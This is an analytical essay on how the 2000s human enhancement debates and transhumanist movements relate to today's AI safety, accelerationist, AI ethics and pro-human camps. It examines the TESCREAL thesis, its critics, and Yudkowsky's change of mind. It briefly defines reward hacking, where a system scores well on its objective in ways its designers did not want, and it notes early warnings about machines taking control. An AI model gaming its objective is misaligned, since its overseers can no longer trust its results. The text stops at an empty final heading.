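# How the human enhancement debates shaped today's AI safety and acceleration coalitions

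## The enhancement debates of the 2000s and the AI camps of 2026

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities or lifespan beyond what health requires. In the 2000s philosophers, scientists, clergy, feminists and disability activists argued in public over whether people should do it, and a small movement, the transhumanists, argued that they should. In 2026 a much larger public is arguing over how fast companies should build artificial intelligence (AI), who should control it, and whether anybody should build machines more capable than people. Some people, organisations and donors have taken part in both disputes, and people now apply a number of the earlier arguments about genes and drugs to AI.

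Writers disagree about how to interpret this overlap. Some see a single movement that changed its subject. Others see a clean break, or worries that anyone thinking about powerful technology would eventually reach. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of who the parties were and a rule for what counts as a connection.

### What people argued over in the 2000s

Cloning set off the public argument. Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. To clone an animal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from an adult body cell and prompt the egg to divide. In 1998, other researchers isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, distinguished two uses of cloned human embryos. One was to start a pregnancy and produce a child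 almost genetically identical to an existing person. The other was research, including the extraction of stem cells, which destroys the embryo. The US House of Representatives had voted to ban both in July 2001. The Council unanimously opposed cloning to produce children but split on research, with ten members favoring a four-year ban and seven favoring letting the work proceed under strict federal regulation. The split followed members' views on the moral status of embryos, so the dispute over research largely continued the one over abortion.

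Other techniques raised the question of design more directly. Embryo selection means testing several embryos from in vitro fertilisation and implanting the one with the preferred genes. Gene editing, then called "germline gene therapy" or genetic engineering, would alter the genes themselves, and the child would pass the change on. Hughes (2009) recounts in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* that in 2001 the legal scholars George Annas and Lori Andrews called for a treaty to make cloning and germline changes a "crime against humanity". People also argued over drugs that might slow ageing, and over healthy people taking Ritalin, Prozac or the stimulant modafinil to think or feel better.

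Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, was the most speculative item. In 1972 Robert Ettinger, the pioneer of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), discussed storing personalities in electronic data banks, according to *Transhumanism* (Farman 2022). Transhumanists cared a good deal about uploading, but it hardly mattered in Washington. Leon Kass, the physician and ethicist who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, sent the Council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) to President George W. Bush with a covering letter. The letter listed the powers the report considered: embryo testing, sex selection, muscle enhancement, slower ageing, the blunting of painful memories, and the alteration of mood and temperament. The list includes neither uploading nor artificial intelligence.

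Two disagreements underlay all these cases. The first was about whether to distinguish treating illness from going beyond it. Kass thought the distinction worth making, since the same techniques could serve both purposes. Hughes called it dubious and proposed that a public health plan ignore it and rank every intervention by the quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how good they are) that each dollar buys. Under that rule, an enhancement could rank above a treatment. The second disagreement was about who has rights. Transhumanists held that any intelligent, self-aware "person" has them, human or not, while their opponents tied rights to being human.

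### Transhumanists, bioconservatives and technoprogressives

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay, but the organised movement began in California in the late 1980s with Max More (born Max O'Connor), a British graduate student. According to Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, More and a fellow student, T.O. Morrow, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992; an email list, begun in 1991, drew thousands of subscribers. These Extropians wanted more intelligence, unlimited lifespans and expansion into space, and most of them wanted the state not to interfere. One of More's five founding principles was "spontaneous order", the belief that voluntary exchange organises society better than government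 does. In a poll of the list in early 2002, 56% of respondents described their politics as libertarian or as "anarchist/self-governance".

The World Transhumanist Association had a wider political range and academic ambitions. Hughes dates it to 1997, but its founder, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, announced it on the Extropians' list on 2 February 1998. The mission statement in *Announcement* (Bostrom 1998) gives the founding year as 1998 and the aim as turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom mentions earlier discussions, which may explain the discrepancy. The association's declaration, published in draft in 1999, asserted a moral right to enhance oneself and warned that intelligent life could go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

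Bioconservatives are opponents of enhancement, religious or secular, who hold that it threatens human nature, dignity or equality. Their critics did much to popularise the label, though Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, was still calling them "bio-Luddites" and "bio-fundamentalists". The bioconservatives' most prominent platform was the President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush established on 28 November 2001 to advise him and to inquire into the meaning of advances in biomedicine (Federal Register, *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics*, 2001). It lasted until June 2009, chaired first by Kass and then by Edmund Pellegrino (The New Atlantis, *The President's Council on Bioethics*). Its members did not all agree, as their vote on research cloning showed. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, a council member, published *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002. Two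 years later, in *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) named equality as transhumanism's likely first victim. Some bioconservatives were on the left, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the Center for Genetics and Society in California.

Technoprogressives are left-wing supporters of enhancement who want it regulated, publicly funded and open to all. James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, was their main organiser and also did the most to map the whole dispute, so much of the record comes from a participant. He called his position "democratic transhumanism" in 2002 and set it out at length in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. A review in the libertarian magazine Reason noted his discomfort with the Extropians' libertarianism and described his project as a "big tent" transhumanism that could attract social democrats, moderates and Greens. Hughes argued that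 libertarian transhumanists needed a state because no insurance policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, and because a frightened public would demand bans unless it had regulators it trusted. He also argued that national health insurance would need to cover genetic enhancement, or the wealthy would have healthier and cleverer children than everyone else.

### Hughes's map of politics

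Hughes started with a familiar two-axis diagram of politics. The economic axis runs from opponents to supporters of taxation, regulation and the welfare state. The cultural axis runs from nationalism and religious conservatism to secularism, civil liberties and minority rights. Libertarians are conservative on the first axis and progressive on the second, while populists are the reverse. Hughes added a third axis, "biopolitics", with transhumanists at one end and bioconservatives at the other. (The word has other senses, and Hughes's *Biopolitics* lists four in modern scholarship.) He thought the new axis was distinct enough that people who agreed on the economy or abortion might disagree about genetic technology, though he did not think it was wholly independent of the other two.

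Three people from his 2009 lists show how it works.

| Person | Economic axis | Cultural axis | Biopolitical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron Bailey, science writer at *Reason* | Conservative | Progressive | For enhancement |
| Marcy Darnovsky, Center for Genetics and Society | Progressive | Progressive | Against |
| Eric Cohen, editor at *The New Atlantis* | Conservative | Conservative | Against |

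Darnovsky and Cohen are on the same side on enhancement, though they sit in opposite corners of the old two-axis diagram. Bailey shares Darnovsky's cultural politics but opposes her on enhancement. Hughes put himself in a fourth position, progressive on all three axes. These positions come from the groups in which Hughes placed people, not from their own statements. His labels also favor the transhumanist side, since he called that end of the axis "progressive", a description Darnovsky had good reason to reject.

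Hughes's favourite evidence was the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband won the right to end her life support in 2005. In a lecture that year, Hughes (2006) noted that Ralph Nader, Jesse Jackson and the Democratic senator Tom Harkin had sided with those trying to keep her alive, while libertarians broke with the Christian right. His three axes give eight corners, some of which he conceded were empty. The slides for *(Trans)humanism & Biopolitics* (Hughes, 2005) label only four: democratic transhumanism, libertarian transhumanism, left bio-Luddism and right bio-Luddism. Populists, who combine cultural conservatism with redistributive economics, have no labelled corner at either end of the new axis.

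Some writers doubted political diagrams of this kind. In *Cyborg Power*, Walker (2003) was tired of attempts to turn the left-right line into a two-dimensional grid. He wrote that a proper map of ideology would need "at least six or seven dimensions", and cited a blog for left-wing transhumanists as his latest evidence. A writer at The New Atlantis discussed Hughes's three axes and thought it might be better to sort transhumanists by their intellectual positions, since the whole matter was academic and remote from practical politics. Dale Carrico, the Berkeley lecturer who did much to define "technoprogressive", denied that a separate biopolitical axis existed, so he saw no reason for the left to make tactical alliances along it.

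The most damaging criticism came from Hughes himself. In December 2020, he wrote in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All* (Hughes 2020) that partisan and class divisions had overtaken his third axis. He now thought education explained much of the divide over technology. In a 2016 survey he cited, 53% of American workers with a college degree said technology had increased their chances of advancing, against a third of those with no college education. He still thought the old framework could place intellectuals who debate technology. That narrower use is a serious limitation for predicting elections, but it matters less for tracing who carried an argument from one dispute to another, because those people were mostly writers, academics, organisers and donors.

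### The four AI camps

AI safety is the research field and movement aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some members work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and others campaign to stop those companies. Many speak of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value.

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few restrictions. Their best-known strand, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, began among pseudonymous writers online in 2022 and later won support from technology investors.

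AI ethics is the research field and movement concerned with discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power in current AI. Many of its scholars consider talk of extinction a distraction from those harms, and some consider it advertising.

The pro-human movement is a left-right alliance, formed in 2025 and 2026, against replacing people with AI. It brings religious conservatives and right-wing populists together with trade unionists and progressives.

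A few smaller communities have supplied these camps, especially AI safety, with people and ideas. Singularitarians expect machines smarter than humans to bring about a sudden transition, and want to shape it. Rationalists are the community around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group all of these with transhumanism, extropianism and cosmism (a philosophy of space expansion and mind uploading) under the acronym TESCREAL.

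| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow launch *Extropy* |
| 1992 | More and Morrow found the Extropy Institute |
| 1993 | The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge publishes his essay on the "Singularity" |
| 1997 | Scottish researchers announce Dolly |
| 1998 | Bostrom announces the World Transhumanist Association |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence |
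| 2001 | Bush creates the President's Council on Bioethics |
| 2002 | Fukuyama publishes *Our Posthuman Future* |
| 2003 | The President's Council on Bioethics publishes *Beyond Therapy* |
| 2004 | Hughes publishes *Citizen Cyborg* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2009 | The President's Council on Bioethics closes |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI |
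| 2020 | Hughes gives up the three-axis map as a guide to mass politics |
| 2022 | Effective accelerationism appears online |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a safety charity, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems |
| 2024 | Gebru and Torres publish their paper on TESCREAL |
| 2025–2026 | The pro-human movement forms |

AI was already a topic among transhumanists in the older dispute. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first Extropian conference in 1994, speaking about how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Hughes's 2005 slides list the Singularity Institute among "transhumanist communities", alongside life extenders and nanotechnologists.

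### Descent, borrowing and convergence

Descent means that the same people or organisations carried on. The evidence is people who recur on staff lists and boards, an organisation that changed its name but kept its staff, or a donor who funded both the earlier and later work. Shared funding is the weakest evidence, since a rich person can back two causes for unrelated reasons, but it is stronger where it kept a particular group of people at work.

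Farman writes that the dissolution of the Extropy Institute led to the formation of the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But the Institute was still holding conferences in 1999 and 2001, so the association cannot have been its successor. The two were instead linked through people. Bostrom recruited on the Extropians' list, and More contributed to the association's founding documents. Such links don't always show that a doctrine was passed on, because people can change their views. In 2000 More rewrote his own principles and replaced "spontaneous order" with a much milder "open society", so a link to him after that date is not necessarily a link to anarcho-capitalism.

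Borrowing means adopting an idea and acknowledging its source. The evidence has to come from the borrower, in a citation, a dedication, or an interview that names the source, so a critic's remark that two doctrines look alike is not enough. Hughes's use of "technoprogressive" qualifies because he credits Carrico with a leading formulation of the term, quotes it, and says where they differ. Carrico emphatically did not consider himself a transhumanist, which shows that a movement can borrow ideas from someone who rejects it.

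Convergence, in which people reach a similar idea independently, is hard to prove because it rests partly on a lack of evidence that one borrowed from another. Ettinger wrote of "transhumanity" in 1972, fifteen years after Julian Huxley's essay. Farman observes that Ettinger did not cite Julian, although he spent several pages on Julian's brother Aldous. Ettinger may have coined the word himself, or he may have read the essay and forgotten it. Without a letter or a draft, we can't tell which, and the same is true of many resemblances between the enhancement and AI disputes.

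Some ideas found in both the enhancement debates and the AI camps may have arisen independently. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) opens by calling the desire for new capacities as ancient as the species, and the anarchist William Godwin was asking in 1793 why man might not one day be immortal. A wish to defeat death is therefore poor evidence that someone was influenced by transhumanist writing such as *Extropy*. Worries about unequal access are also weak evidence of influence. Fukuyama, who wanted to hold enhancement back, warned that its benefits would probably be out of reach for people in the poorest countries, while Hughes, who wanted to spread it, warned that the rich would buy advantages for their children. Since opponents had such similar worries, people probably raise them about any expensive and powerful technology, and someone who raises them about AI in 2026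 may not have been influenced by either writer.

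## The claim that AI safety and acceleration are one transhumanist movement

The most ambitious account of the connection treats AI safety and accelerationism as rival wings of a single transhumanist movement. Its best-known defenders are Gebru and Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL. Gebru studies bias in AI systems and watched believers in superintelligence gain influence over her field. Torres spent years among the longtermists before deciding that their philosophy was dangerous.

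In its strongest form, the claim is that the people who set the goals in both camps want much the same future, with superhuman machines, digital minds, vastly longer lives and settlements in space. This could be true even if some AI engineers are not transhumanists and the two camps loathe each other. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event with Gebru, Torres said that the camps share this vision and differ mainly over how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people at most mental work, is to kill everybody.

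If that is right, someone could change sides by revising a single probability. Yudkowsky is nearly an example. By Torres's account, he became more anxious about the Singularity in the early 2000s and is now the leading "doomer". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, on the other side, puts the chance of doom very low. Torres noted in a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", possibly as a joke.

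### From seven ideologies to the AGI laboratories

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They looked for the answer in the writings of its leaders, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper section by section and supplies most of the names and dates below.

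| Ideology | Central belief | Tie to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Torres calls it the "backbone" of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit | First organised form of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will cause a rupture in history | An Extropian, Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 |
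| Cosmism | Uploaded minds and AIs should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its manifesto in 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky, who had been an Extropian, founded LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Torres describes it as Rationalists turning to ethics |
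| Longtermism | Most people who could ever exist would live in the far future, so improving it should come first | Grew up within effective altruism, drawing on Bostrom |

The effective altruism row is the weakest. The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and it first focused on global poverty. Rationalists influenced the movement, but people who joined it to buy malaria nets had not come through LessWrong or *Extropy*.

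Gebru and Torres give four grounds for treating the seven ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies descend from transhumanism, and through it from eugenics, and their communities overlap. They share a religious pattern of paradise and doom, with AGI as the cause of either. Their members, Gebru and Torres argue, often hold the older eugenicists' prejudices about intelligence. The ideologies also greatly influence the technology industry, partly because several billionaires subscribe to them. Common ancestry and overlapping membership are the strongest evidence for a single movement. Separate movements can also be influential, and expecting paradise or doom is not distinctive, since Christians expect both. Torres compares the bundle to suburban sprawl, in which towns grow together until nobody can find the borders.

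The argument linking the bundle to the laboratories starts from the fact that nobody agrees on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who edited the first book on the subject, meant a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Engineers cannot design a proper safety test for a machine that is supposed to do anything, so Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies regard it as the obvious thing to build. They answer that the founders and funders believe in it. These people think AGI is worth building because they hope it will bring utopia, and their fear of apocalypse gives them a reason to want the right people to build it first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that companies use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for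 present harms. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but calls the ideologies "no less integral" in the Truthdig essay.

That inference is better supported for the early years than for 2026. Contributors to Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book described general intelligence as an unpopular subject, and Gebru recalled that people in her field used to laugh at Musk's warnings about it. DeepMind's founders were probably not following the market when they set out to build AGI in 2010. After ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, investors could put money into AI without having any view about posthumans. Ideology may explain why the companies exist but little of their present size.

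### Gleiberman's account of a rebranding

Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, argues that the overlap was planned, though it could also have come about without a plan. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, the Extropians' hostility to government had become a liability by the late 1990s, so Bostrom, Hughes, the philosopher David Pearce and others founded more respectable organisations and presented their programme as humanitarian work, which she calls "transhumanitarianism". In one strand, promoters presented superintelligence and life extension as ways of saving lives. In the other, they stressed preventing existential risk. Gleiberman thinks the second worked better because its promoters admitted the dangers of their own technologies in advance, a tactic she calls "inoculation", while still calling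 for people to build them.

She relies mainly on what the transhumanists themselves published:

- In a 2002 essay, Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and commit themselves to safety.
- In the same year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else.
- In 2003, Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" gave utilitarians a reason to put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology.
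- In 2006, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work, and that it should take most of our effort even if the alternative were feeding the starving.

Gleiberman also finds the Extropians' published goals strikingly similar to the projects promoted in 2022 by the FTX Future Fund, a charity led by two co-founders of effective altruism.

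Her best evidence is the Singularity Institute's appeal. In it, the institute made the effective altruists' characteristic argument, about doing the most good with a given amount of money, nine years before the Centre for Effective Altruism formed. But "Trojan horse" implies a disguise, and we can't tell from published documents whether transhumanists disguised their views or changed their minds. Hughes, at least, was open about his politics. The dates also make it hard to see talk of risk as a tactic that transhumanists adopted once the humanitarian one had proved too weak, because the two strands ran side by side. The World Transhumanist Association's declaration already included a warning about extinction in its 1999 draft, three years before Hughes gave his advice, and de Grey's life-saving appeal came three years after Bostrom's essay on risk.

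### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Other writers have made the same claim in different terms. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the shared outlook "the ideology of technological salvation". His description centers on one belief rather than the list of seven, so it doesn't depend on whether, say, cosmism belongs in the group.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, cites Becker's phrase but prefers "AI cult". The essay appeared in September, three months after SpaceX went public with a pitch based partly on AGI being imminent. Maréchal argues that politicians and journalists now treat the believers' conclusions as settled fact, above all the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, but find the stranger tenets, such as uploading and posthuman successors, too bizarre to discuss. Maréchal pairs the cult with the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic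 current of thought, and calls the combination technofascism. That label fits the essay's main example, Elon Musk, better than it fits AI safety campaigners who ask legislatures to restrain AI companies.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to AI safety. It traces the field's roots through Gebru and Torres's bundle and argues that fear of apocalypse has spurred its members to build AGI first. It adds that the "humanity" these people hope to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) offers a more modest version, which doesn't require anyone to belong to a movement. It groups the experts who expect AGI as "transformationalists". They disagree in public about when AGI will come and whether it will be a blessing, but they share assumptions about technology, progress and the direction of history.

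### Objections and replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts much of this modest version. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree about very little, but their quarrel makes sense only if human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant looking at American politics would notice at once that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and equal laws, and the term "liberal democracy" would help the peasant understand their disagreements. Brennan sees "TESCREAL" as helping a confused outsider in the same way.

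Brennan argues that Torres wrongly assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI and reject transhumanism entirely. According to Brennan, Torres and the longtermists disagree about AI largely over a question of fact, since people who think AI might cause extinction within thirty years worry about AI, while people who don't think so are more worried about climate change. If so, a person can join the safety camp without adopting any of the seven ideologies. The comparison with American politics also weakens the one-movement claim more than Brennan's concession suggests, because a shared belief in voting doesn't make Republicans and Democrats two wings of one movement.

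Torres's definitions support Brennan's point. Early in the Truthdig essay, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The looser definition would include an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong, whatever that person thinks about posthumans.

Gebru and Torres have a reply, part of which they made before Brennan wrote. Torres conceded in 2023 that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but insisted that the most influential ones often do. In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper likewise says that the ideologies drive the AGI race even though many people working on AGI do not subscribe to them. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about leaders, but it gives up any claim about the rank and file and leaves open how many of today's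 leaders hold these views.

In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected more harshly that the thesis relies on the same kind of reasoning as conspiracy theories. Hughes was hardly neutral, since he had helped build the movement under attack, but some arguments for the thesis are open to this criticism. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Musk consistently warns of apocalypse when he cannot control a company pursuing AGI, and then starts his own. That may be true of Musk, but if the same reasoning is applied to everyone, both enthusiasm for AI and alarm about it become signs of membership, and it is hard to say what evidence could count against the thesis.

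But a conspiracy requires secret coordination, and Gebru and Torres mostly cite public writings, shared conferences and disclosed grants. The sprawl Torres describes could happen without a plan. The conspiracy objection is stronger against Gleiberman, whose Trojan horse argument depends on people having intended to hide something.

In a newsletter post that Maréchal cites, Torres also answered readers who dislike the acronym, observing that other critics describe the same thing under other names. Becker calls it the "ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Maréchal tells colleagues put off by the word that they can use a different one. These replies address the complaint about the label, but the overlap between the critics' descriptions is only modest evidence that the thing they describe exists, because these critics read and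 cite one another.

### Common origin, common membership and common goal

Much of the dispute comes from conflating claims that need different evidence. Showing that the camps have a common origin requires founding documents, mailing lists and acknowledged debts that trace each camp back to transhumanism. The evidence must also account for people who arrived by another route. Gebru herself gave two important examples, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the technique behind today's AI systems and now warn of catastrophe. She said that neither had been in the bundle, and that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. If she is right about Bengio, he borrowed an argument that came partly from transhumanism without having belonged to the movement himself.

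The claim of common membership is about people today, so testing it requires the affiliations, with dates, of each camp's leaders. It also requires a fair sample, because a search for people with ties to several of the seven ideologies will find some, such as Bostrom, who has ties to nearly all of them. Measuring the share of leading safety advocates and accelerationists who have such ties requires counting those who have none.

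The strongest form of the claim is that safety advocates and accelerationists share a goal, and it is also the hardest to establish. Intellectual ancestry and affiliation can't establish it, because someone who was an Extropian in 1995 may want something else today. The evidence has to be what people say they want and what they would give up to get it. One test is whether safety advocates would accept a safe world that never builds superintelligence or produces posthumans. Those who would accept it do not share the accelerationists' goal. Yudkowsky's answer would be complicated. He wants AI research halted indefinitely, which no accelerationist could support, but when someone asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that as long as enough survived to rebuild the population, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

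## The AI safety field's account of its break with transhumanism

People who work on AI safety usually say that their field broke with transhumanism. They agree that transhumanists were among the first to take superhuman machines seriously enough to fear them. But some of those transhumanists turned against the plan to build such machines quickly, and the field they started has since filled with computer scientists who never read *Extropy* and are not especially interested in living forever. Yudkowsky is the best test of this account because he published the original plan, gave it up, and has written at length about why.

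### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky used the Extropians' mailing list to announce two web pages. His message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996), summarized one with the slogan "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence.

Yudkowsky later attributed the haste to his upbringing. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky 2008), he recalls reading the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle at age nine and dividing the world into scientists and engineers, who had raised living standards, and their opponents, who had resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When someone said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence.

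Yudkowsky first began to doubt this view in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines molecule by molecule. Fellow enthusiasts claimed that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and some spoke of impregnable diamond-like walls. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb. By the end of the argument he believed that a technology could wipe out intelligent life on Earth, yet his plans hardly changed. He still wanted AI as soon as possible, but now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

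*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) contains the timetable behind that conclusion. If nobody intervened, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology in about 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. People with brains altered in childhood would begin contributing in 2030. Enhancement would therefore come too late, whereas money and programmers could speed up AI, so he proposed to finish a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He said supporters should resist regulation of AI, evade it if it passed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary. He doubted it mattered whether a mature mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI, and he thought humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity it got.

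In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out to design an AI with benevolent goals. By his own later account, this work began as a contingency plan, though it looks like a change of mind. He had assumed that a superintelligence would discover real moral values if they exist, and that Friendly AI would be needed only in the unlikely case that none existed. He still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had the money.

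*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay Yudkowsky published in 2008, puts the real break in late 2002. He looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that if they had done anything, the result would have been a catastrophe. "I knew I had to stop," he wrote. He stopped only his own rush to write code. He didn't call on governments to stop anyone else, and he still hoped to build a safe AI once he knew how. In a book chapter drafted a few years after the break, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

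The call for a general halt came some twenty years after the private one. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) recounts how Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on April Fools' Day 2022. The post was ostensibly a joke, but he meant its premise, that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend). In a March 2023 essay in *Time*, he demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, takes a similar position. *The Problem*, its statement of that position, recommends that nobody build superintelligence, "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can survive it. MIRI also published a draft treaty to accompany *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky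 and Soares 2025).

| Premise | Around 2000 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed human intelligence and would then determine the future | Held | Held |
| The survival of intelligent life matters more than any individual life | Held | Held |
| People should become much smarter than they are | Held | Held |
| A superintelligence will probably behave well | Held | Dropped |
| Speed is the best protection | Held | Dropped |
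| Governments should keep out of AI | Held | Dropped |

Yudkowsky broke with the Singularitarians who wanted superhuman machines as fast as possible, but he remained a transhumanist. He dropped three premises about AI without changing his view of technology in general. *Raised in Technophilia*, written six years after the break, argues that slow drug approval in the United States has caused far more deaths than it has prevented. Another of his essays, *Singularity Fun Theory*, considers whether minds much smarter than ours would run out of new things to enjoy, which would worry only someone who hopes such minds will exist.

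He also did not have to leave transhumanism to become worried, since the World Transhumanist Association was already warning of extinction while he was still planning for 2005. Both sides of the dispute were transhumanists, so "break with transhumanism" describes it poorly.

### Turing, Wiener, Good and the later converts

The history of the idea gives the field's account better support. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them eventually to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines better than people at designing machines design ever better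 ones. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

All three wrote decades before the Extropy Institute existed, and the Singularity Institute acknowledged the debt. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin their case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good. This history suits the field because it shows transhumanists borrowing from mathematicians. Good also changed his mind. His 1965 paper opened by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

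But nobody built a research programme on these warnings for 35 years, and the people who finally did had met the idea among transhumanists. So *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In its account, engineers entered the field with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the philosophers' fears into five technical problems. One of them is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

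The later converts to AI safety vary in how independent they were of transhumanism. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, built his 2019 book *Human Compatible* around Wiener's point about purposes, but an edition of the textbook published a decade earlier had referred readers to Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. Bengio came to AI safety through Tegmark, if Gebru is right. Hinton is the most independent of the three. When he left Google in 2023, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, but had changed his mind because of recent language models.

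Hinton's case suggests that AI safety would have existed without transhumanists, only later. Once language models could hold a conversation, some of the people who built them would probably have reread Turing and Good. A field that started in 2023 would have lacked twenty years of arguments about superintelligence, and might well have focused first on misuse and unreliable products. Transhumanists affected the field without inventing the worry, by working on it while academic AI researchers still found it embarrassing.

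The field now has many more people than its founding group. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers devoted purely to safety and 9,634 authors who had written on safety but not on ethics. They selected papers by keywords and then with a language model, and their definition of safety includes robustness, so many of these authors may be engineers who work on problems such as making a classifier reliable in bad weather and have no view on extinction. The count is good evidence that a person can now work in AI safety without any involvement in transhumanism, but it doesn't show what the field's leaders believe.

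Opponents still target Yudkowsky first. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the automation company Mechanize, complain that the safety community has no central argument to answer but "does have a central figure". Opponents have an obvious reason to pick the most extreme representative. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the 2025 book, describes a large incrementalist wing whose members prefer a cautious tone and good relations with companies and governments, and think MIRI's bluntness does harm.

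### Vinge on amplifying people instead of building machines

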